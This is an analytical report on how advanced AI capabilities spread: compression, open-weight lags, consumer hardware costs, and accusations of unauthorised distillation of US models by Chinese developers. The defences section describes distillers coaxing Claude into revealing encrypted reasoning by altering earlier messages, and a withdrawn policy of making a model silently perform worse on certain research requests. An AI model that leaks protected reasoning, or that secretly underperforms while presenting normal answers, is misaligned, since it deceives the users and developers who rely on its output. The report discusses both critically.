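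The price per token depends on chip costs, serving software, model size, compression and the seller's profit margin. It doesn't account for how many tokens the model uses. Epoch has found that the average length of reasoning models' answers grows about fivefold a year. If the price per token falls tenfold while answers become five times as long, the price of an answer only halves.

AISI's tests show how much pricing decisions can matter. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, or 45 times less. The models came out five months apart. The technology is very unlikely to have become 45 times more efficient in that time, so much of the difference must come from what the two companies choose to charge.

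The MIT researchers tried to separate these causes. They looked only at open-weight models, which many companies compete to host, so profit margins should be thin. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed a roughly threefold improvement per year to better algorithms. That figure includes compression and everything else that makes a model cheaper to run on the same chip.

### Dividing the credit

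Epoch attributes the short consumer-card lag to distillation, larger consumer cards, and open-weight developers increasing their training compute about as fast as closed ones. It did not measure how much each contributed. Its August 2025 scores allow a rough calculation of the effects of quantisation and larger cards. The table shows the best score on the Artificial Analysis index by 5 August 2025 under different memory limits.

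| Card and precision | Largest model that fits | Best model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 16-bit | 11 billion | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 42 |
| RTX 4090, 4-bit | 28 billion | gpt-oss-20B | 49 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit | 40 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 53 |

Using 4 bits instead of 16 on the newer card raised the best available score from 42 to 53. Among frontier models, o1-mini scored 43 in September 2024 and o1 scored 52 that December. Quantisation therefore shortened the lag by about three months, assuming that 4-bit copies score nearly as well as the tested models. The larger card added 4 points, equivalent to a little over a month at the same rate.

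These gains happen only once, because a card owner who has already moved to 4 bits can't do so again, and 2-bit weights usually do serious damage. To keep pace with the frontier, models of a given size also have to improve, and they have. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 26 in September 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 51 in July 2025. The frontier rose by the same 25 points over those ten months, from 43 to 68. Neither fewer bits nor larger cards can explain the improvement between the two 32B models, so it must come from training, including distillation.

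The effect of distillation is much harder to separate from that of other improvements in training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model scored 41 in January 2025, 15 points above Qwen2.5-32B. Six weeks later, Alibaba's QwQ-32B reached 48 through reinforcement learning. If Alibaba didn't train QwQ-32B on a stronger model's output, distillation brought the 15-point gain forward by only a few weeks. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to settle this, and some may have distilled closed models without permission.

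| Cause | Measured effect | Contribution to a shorter consumer-card lag |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 3.7 times as many parameters on the same card | About 3 months, a rough calculation |
| Larger cards | Limit raised from 28 to 40 billion parameters | About 1 month, a rough calculation |
| Distillation | Similar or better scores for far less training | Unknown, possibly large |
| Pruning | 1.6 times smaller in Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Unknown, probably small so far |
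| Other training and data improvements | 25 index points in ten months at 32 billion parameters, including any distillation | Probably the largest, a guess |

Epoch AI estimates that new techniques and better data make models of a given quality about 3 times cheaper to develop each year. Developers have also trained small models for longer. According to Epoch AI, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022.

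### Whether the lags will last

A lag measured for one model may not hold for the next. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model, but this does not mean that another open-weight model would match the best model of that day four months later. AISI makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that came after the models GLM-5.2 matched and brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen.

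The open-weight lag will stay the same only if well-funded developers keep releasing their best weights and finding ways to catch up with companies that spend more. The consumer-card lag also depends on small models continuing to improve at the same number of parameters, and on cards having enough memory for longer tasks.

Differences in compute are the best reason to expect wider lags. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. A developer with less compute is limited to fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Closed companies may also keep their strongest models private. Measures based on public releases would then understate the gap, and outsiders would have only weaker models to distil from.

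New kinds of task could have the same effect. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. It expects open models to stay close in coding, however. In AISI's tests, the lag is already larger on long autonomous tasks. The Decoder reports that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

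Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report the opposite trend. They divide recent history into three eras and find that in each era, open models took about half as long as in the one before to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the researchers chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They say they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

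The lags could plausibly widen, but the measurements do not yet clearly support this. The cyber lag that AISI measured shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, and Epoch's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from a different test. Even if the lags widen, people with consumer cards will keep gaining abilities that once required a frontier model, though later, as long as models with those abilities fit in the memory they have.

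## Who can run an advanced model, and on what

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but the strongest ones need far more memory than most people's computers have. Access can mean using a model on a company's servers, running a private copy, modifying that copy, or running thousands of copies at once. Compression helps with each to a different degree.

### Using, running, modifying and copying

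Using a hosted model takes only an account and an internet connection. Compression can make the service cheaper to run, but the company hosting the model decides whom to serve and whether to pass on the savings.

Compression matters most for running a private copy, because that depends on memory. The weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B take up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for an RTX 5090, but about 14 GB at 4.25 bits.

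Modifying a model takes more memory than running it. Besides the weights, ordinary fine-tuning stores a correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections. This commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 GB for the same model. The owner can instead keep the 4-bit weights fixed and train only a LoRA add-on, and this training may fit on one card.

Whether someone can run thousands of copies of a model depends on how many chips they have. A busy server is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. Distilling the model into a smaller one reduces the arithmetic, but 4-bit weights alone don't. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by the founder of a company that helps people run models locally, describes about 15 agents using Qwen 3.5-27B on eight RTX 3090 cards. At that rate, 1,000 agents would need more than 530 cards, though this estimate is rough because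 Osman gives no speeds.

Large operators also get more out of each chip because they can process many users' questions together, which someone with one machine at home can rarely do. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured the energy that an Nvidia B200 data-centre chip used to answer questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. The chip used 6,449 joules per question when it handled them one at a time and 548 when it handled 64 together.

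### What fits on which machine

The table lists a strong model for each type of machine.

| Machine | Memory | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 8 GB | Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model |
| One consumer card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | Qwen 3.6-27B |
| High-end laptop or small desktop (Apple M4 Max) | 128 GB | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| One server (eight RTX PRO 6000 cards) | 768 GB | GLM-5.2 |
| Rented cluster (sixteen H200 cards) | 2,256 GB | Kimi K3 |

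Phones are still much weaker than the other machines. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a 4-bit Qwen3-4B answered 38.0% of questions correctly on the iPhone and took 37 seconds per question. On the M4 Max, it answered 44.5% correctly and took 3.5 seconds per question. Osman says an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, but he doesn't name the model or a test.

Apple's M4 Max holds larger models than the RTX 5090 but reads its memory less than a third as fast. On the M4 Max, a compressed MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5% of 80 command-line tasks, compared with 39.7% for the original on eight data-centre cards. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the M4 Max took 11 times as long.

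The best model for a consumer card depends on the task. Muse Glimmer, for example, is better than Qwen 3.6-27B at using tools. Osman says Qwen 3.6-27B beats Qwen 3.5-397B, which is only a few months older and has 15 times as many parameters. In Alibaba's own results, the smaller model scores higher on some coding tests, but the larger one still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

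GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 420 GB in Nvidia's 4-bit format, so it fits on the server with room for long texts. Kimi K3 does not. At 4.25 bits per parameter, its weights need

2.8 × 10^12 × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10^12 bytes,

or about 1.5 TB. That would fill 47 cards of 32 GB before the software stored any working memory. Eight B200 chips, with 192 GB each, could hold the weights but would have only 48 GB left for every user's key-value cache.

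Further compression can't make Kimi K3 fit on a single RTX 5090. Epoch AI allows 22.8 GB for weights on that card, so each parameter would have to take up less than a tenth of a bit. The model is therefore open to everyone, but mainly organisations can run it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* points out that companies and governments can customise it and run it on their own systems.

Individuals will probably get similar abilities from later, smaller models. Osman predicts that a 32 GB card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. That requires shrinking 744 billion parameters to about 40 billion, a little over four halvings. If the size needed for a given score halves every three to four months, as the densing law suggests, this would take 13 to 17 months. Osman's prediction fits that trend, which comes from short tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding and may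 not hold for long agent tasks.

### The memory shortage

When Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one gaming card could run models close to the frontier, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported that the cheapest one in the United States was $4,999. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* found the card only from marketplace sellers, for $6,549 or more. Graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

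The price rise has been steepest for the card with the most memory. The table uses Tom's Hardware's prices.

| Card | Memory | Launch price | 2026 price | 2026 price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $761 | $48 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,549 | $97 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,999 | $156 |

The 47 cards needed to hold Kimi K3's weights would have cost about $94,000 at the launch price. They would now cost $235,000 to $308,000, depending on which reported price is used.

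AI is the main cause. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that data-centre chips use a fast, expensive kind of memory that competes with ordinary memory for factory capacity. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and they have shifted production towards data centres. Laptop prices have risen too. The head of Micron, one of the three, expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

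Compression softens the effect because it lets buyers choose a card with less memory and lose little capability. In August 2025, gpt-oss-20B scored only 4 points below the best model for an RTX 5090 on the Artificial Analysis index. Its weights take up about 12 GB, so they fit on the 16 GB card that now costs $761.

### What local models can do for ordinary users

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how many everyday questions a local model can answer, counting any model with up to 20 billion active parameters as local. They used about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. For the chat prompts, a local model succeeded if a language model judged its answer at least as good as the one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. For the other questions, its answer had to match a reference answer.

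The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of questions, the best of 2024 on 48.7%, and the best of 2025, gpt-oss-120B, on 71.3%. gpt-oss-120B did much better on chat than on reasoning problems, and it needs a machine such as the 128 GB M4 Max, which few people own. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary gaming card, succeeded on 57.5%.

The study's headline figure of 88.7% is higher, but it exaggerates what a user would get because it is based on picking the best of more than 20 models for each question. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time, and the user would not know which. The 71.3% figure is more realistic, though the questions were in English and needed only one reply, and Qwen3-235B was not the strongest model available even in 2025.

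The study gives several reasons to run a model locally, including privacy and unreliable or expensive internet connections. Osman adds that the owner of a model can adapt it and keep using it after a company withdraws its service. Language can be another reason, as with the pruned Bielik model for Polish. But neither Osman nor Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted how many people run local models for these reasons.

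Buying a graphics card to run a model locally is unlikely to save a single user money. In August 2025, hosting companies charged $0.45 per million tokens generated by Qwen3-32B. At that rate, the $4,999 to $6,549 price of an RTX 5090 would buy 11 to 15 billion tokens. Running a 4-bit copy for one user, the card could generate at most about 100 tokens a second, so it would need three and a half to four and a half years of continuous use to produce as many. At the card's launch price, it would have needed about 17 months. These estimates exclude electricity. Local use makes more financial sense for people who already own the hardware, or for companies that can keep it busy with many requests at once.

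### Smaller versions of hosted models

Companies also use small models to cut their own costs. They can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this for 80 million questions, using four small models on Apple machines and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Software that chose the right model 80% of the time cut the total cost by 59%, mainly because the small models needed less computation. A company could save in a similar way by running both sizes in its own data centre.

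Customers rarely learn how a company made its cheaper model, because companies that keep their weights private seldom publish even a model's size. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) guesses that Anthropic distilled Claude Fable 5 from the larger Claude Mythos Preview. The two models have estimated scores of 160 and 161 on Epoch AI's index, but similar scores can't show how either was trained.

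### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out an influential argument about who gains new abilities first. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys computation, at a rate that depends on hardware, and algorithms turn that computation into performance:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(investment))

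Both conversions improve over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

This has two consequences. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability would cost $1 billion today, and that the cost falls tenfold every two years. A developer with $100 million could afford to train one after two years, and a developer with $1 million after six. By then, $100 million would buy a model that would cost $100 billion to train today.

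The biggest spender reaches each new ability first and stays ahead, unless further progress stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first at large developers and then spread. Their argument concerns the cost of training, but compression has similar effects on the cost of running a model. It reduces the memory needed for a given ability and allows a more capable model to fit in a given amount of memory.

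The access effect has held up well, with local models' success rate rising from 23.2% to 71.3%. But the basic version of the argument is based on the assumption that people can only use models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model's weights removes the need to train one. When a company publishes a model like Kimi K3, anyone whose hardware has enough memory can use it the same day, whatever it cost to train.

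Recent evidence also supports the performance effect, at least for general ability. scaling01 gives Kimi K3 a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index and estimates that it trails the best US models by about five months. The lag was shorter on some tasks. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips only 37 days after that model's release.

Dangerous abilities probably still appear first at large developers, with some exceptions. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A similar specialised model could help someone without a large budget design a biological weapon.

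A more serious problem is that some large developers publish their weights. If one of them is the first to reach a dangerous ability, or discovers it only after release, the ability spreads at once. Large developers are likely to get there first, but that doesn't guarantee any delay before others follow.

### Is there time to prepare?

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people. They want governments to use this time to prepare. Developers could tell governments what they have found and use their best models to fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could also control physical supplies, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Even after others caught up, large developers would still have enough chips to run many more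 copies of their models for defence.

This period could last most of a year. scaling01 extends past trends to estimate that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 release (with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months). This is longer than Kimi K3's lag because Mythos Preview was a large jump. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it six weeks before the release, which adds a little more time. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and assumes that the trend continues.

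The main objection is that much of this time may pass before anyone can use it. If the period lasts eight months, and it takes two months to recognise the danger and three to write the software fixes, only three remain to install them. Many organisations take longer than that. New laws on laboratory supplies would probably take years. Better models also may not help with every threat. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

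Several months are probably enough to fix widely used software that updates automatically, but not to replace old equipment or set up new controls on biology. Governments would need to start on the last two before a dangerous ability appears. Pilz and colleagues also recommend preparing such measures in advance.

Hardware requirements can delay some misuse. As long as a dangerous model needs a cluster, many people who want to misuse it will have to rent one, and the cloud company can check who they are and cut off their access. Those who own enough servers can already avoid these checks. Once a model with the same ability fits on a single consumer graphics card, anyone who can afford the card can avoid them too.

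## Distillation without the model owner's permission

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, customers can copy some of the model's abilities by training other models on its answers. This distillation is unauthorised if the model's owner forbids it. Since early 2026, US companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation on a very large scale.

### Where permission ends

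| Case | Does the owner allow it? | Unauthorised distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a small version of its own model, or licenses someone else to | Yes | No |
| A researcher fine-tunes a model on 5,000 saved answers | Depends on the terms and on what the new model is for | Possibly |
| A developer scrapes web pages that happen to contain a chatbot's answers | The developer may never have agreed to any terms | Unclear |
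| A company collects millions of answers through false accounts | No | Yes |

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They made 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. It is debatable whether a university's modified copy of Qwen competes with OpenAI.

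A developer who scrapes billions of web pages may unknowingly collect ChatGPT answers that people have posted on forums. A model trained on those pages could pick up some of ChatGPT's phrasing, so a resemblance between two models is weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for many variations of the same prompt, sent from coordinated accounts and concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable in training. A single such prompt, asking for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning, would look harmless. The number of requests isn't enough evidence either, since a popular coding product can send millions of them.

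### Terms of service and the law

Terms of service are a contract. If a customer breaks them, the company can close the account or sue, but breaking a contract is not usually a crime. The contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it may not cover someone who downloads a dataset of the model's answers that another person collected.

Other areas of law are harder to apply. US copyright protects works by human authors, so it is doubtful that it covers text written by a model. A company could argue that hidden reasoning is a trade secret, but that argument is weaker for the visible answers, which it sells to anyone with an account. Using false identities to get access may break other laws, regardless of what the user does with the answers.

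Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, but US officials told Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some ways of collecting model output could amount to intellectual property theft. Both can be true because a lawful technique can use unlawfully acquired data. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global, a Chinese intellectual property specialist said that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Chinese developers are unsure too. One person told Reuters that they had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

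### The companies' accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's output to build a model without safety guardrails. It said the activity continued and changed form when OpenAI tried to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it made similar accusations against at least seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

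| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Also accused |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice.

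At its peak, the Alibaba operation made almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, far more than a person typing questions would send.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February report with high confidence, using IP addresses, account records and information from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to make the basic accusation credible.

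Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's accusations because the records are private. In her testimony to the US Senate, AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) was careful to describe the 16 million exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be" distillation attempts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. It has long supported restrictions on chip sales to China and says distillation undermines them.

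The totals probably include exchanges that never became training examples. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which produces very little text, though the scores are useful in reinforcement learning. Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

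### The US agencies' report

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

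The agencies go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of the effort the companies put into collecting the data, but it doesn't show how much that data improved their models.

The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek drew on US models including GPT-5 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, or they may have the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot is also puzzling because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

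The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, so this data could probably have influenced only the last stages of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports just one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class or the stronger Mythos class. Infobae describes an attempt to distill Fable by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to an older model. There is little public evidence for the agencies' claim, though they may have unpublished evidence.

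They have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. If DeepSeek used other companies' models to write part of its training data, the figure leaves out what those models cost to build.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so comparing them with ordinary training data requires assuming how many tokens each exchange yields. If each yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, or about 1,500 words, then 16 million exchanges yield 32 billion tokens. A short answer might yield 500 tokens and a long reasoning trace 10,000. The table compares the results with the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.

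| Usable tokens per exchange | 16 million exchanges | Share of 36 trillion | Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | Share of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | 0.02% | 76 billion | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.09% | 302 billion | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 0.4% | 1.5 trillion | 4.2% |

Even the highest estimate is a small fraction of the data used in a large model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The accused companies still had to collect trillions of tokens elsewhere and pay for the computation.

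Fine-tuning needs much less data. DeepSeek trained R1's student models on about 800,000 examples. A company that collected 16 million exchanges would have 20 times as many, so it could discard most of them and still have plenty. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February amount to less than a fifth of that fine-tuning set.

### The Reuters review and the replies

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These records are a useful check because they do not depend on American companies' account data. They show that distillation from US models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

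Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. A former Alibaba engineer explained that the approach is appealing because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it in training many times.

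These papers openly name their American teacher models, so the researchers apparently saw nothing shameful in the practice. The documents are good evidence that it is common, but weaker evidence about the campaigns through false accounts, which nobody would describe in a patent. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

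China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' report the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry had said in July that US companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry's reply defends the technique, which Anthropic and the US agencies also accept as legitimate, but doesn't address the false accounts.

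Some American companies also objected to how officials were treating distillation. According to Caixin Global's summary, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter dated 24 July that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary methods of developing models with unauthorised data collection, and to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. They have interests of their own, as Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a distilled open-weight model, less than three weeks later. The distinction is still sensible, because a broad ban on distillation would also cover a company shrinking its own model.

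### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese models trail US models by only months, even though US export controls have limited their developers' access to advanced chips for years. Training on a stronger model's answers is one way to save compute, but better algorithms could also account for part of the saving.

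In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They tested whether Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and how far it could get in a simulated attack on a company's network.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
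| Score on exploiting browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why the model does well on general tests but badly on hacking tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would include plenty of ordinary programming but few working attacks. A model trained on them would show the same gap. The institutes had switched off the US models' filters, so their tests measured abilities that a distiller could hardly copy.

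The argument is plausible, but the scores have other possible explanations, and the institutes do not discuss distillation. Open-weight models generally trail further on long or unfamiliar tasks than on popular benchmarks. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills. Chinese models also did not stay this weak at hacking for long. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A better test would compare Kimi K3's shortfall on hacking with its shortfall on equally hard tasks that Claude's filters allow.

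In the autumn of 2026, US companies made distillation harder, which provided a rough test of whether Chinese developers depended on it. If they did, their work should have slowed. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not by the 26th. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

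A second report, unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026), gives similar evidence. It cites a since-deleted article in the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, in which a researcher at a large Chinese company said that getting useful data might now take ten attempts instead of one. Someone in the AI data business told 36Kr that the defences might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip restrictions do.

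These three people are anonymous, and large models often run late for other reasons. New US limits on chip access also came the same month, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to nine, but cites both causes.

Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and money in the later stages of training. The agencies' claim that it is the core of the developers' work is harder to support, because distillation supplies little of a model's training text and training on the rest takes a lot of computation. Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without distilled data, which would settle the question.

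### Defences and what they cost

Providers can't hide the answers they sell, so they try to make large-scale collection slow, expensive and less useful. They check who opens an account, and they use classifiers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun sharing information about suspected distillers.

The reasoning trace is the most valuable thing to protect, because it teaches a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning before sending it to developers, but distillers found they could sometimes get Claude to reveal it by changing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response. The service reports an error if a developer returns encrypted reasoning after altering the messages, tools or instructions that came before it. The developer can choose to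 drop the reasoning instead, and the model continues without it. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

The rule also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages to save memory, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task. Their developers now have to rewrite that code or drop the reasoning, which can make the model write many more tokens. To limit the disruption, Anthropic applies the rule on most of the affected models only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. It applies to every developer account on the newest two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

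The companies report large effects. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic said in October that early evidence showed a 90 to 99% fall in how much data unauthorised distillers could extract. The researcher who spoke of ten attempts instead of one was describing a fall of about 90%, the lower end of that range. But the companies produced these figures themselves, and distillers may find new methods that the companies' tests did not cover.

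A more controversial defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the US agencies recommend subtly altering responses and suggest that providers could also quietly switch suspects to a weaker model. Secrecy makes the defence harder for distillers to probe, but customers whom the provider suspects by mistake won't know they have a reason to complain.

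Even a good detector could wrongly flag many accounts. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 accounts that belong to distillers and 9,900 that belong to honest customers.

Anthropic had already tried a secret safeguard and abandoned it. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation said that the model would become less effective, without notice, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. That category is wider than distillation and could include legitimate research. The policy caused an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its explanation that it chose an invisible safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be sturdier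 and takes longer to build. Anthropic replaced the secret limit with a policy of openly switching to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users each time this happened.

### US policy

On 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios published a memorandum accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models' abilities. He warned that distillation lets these groups release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. The State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign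 governments, TechRadar reported.

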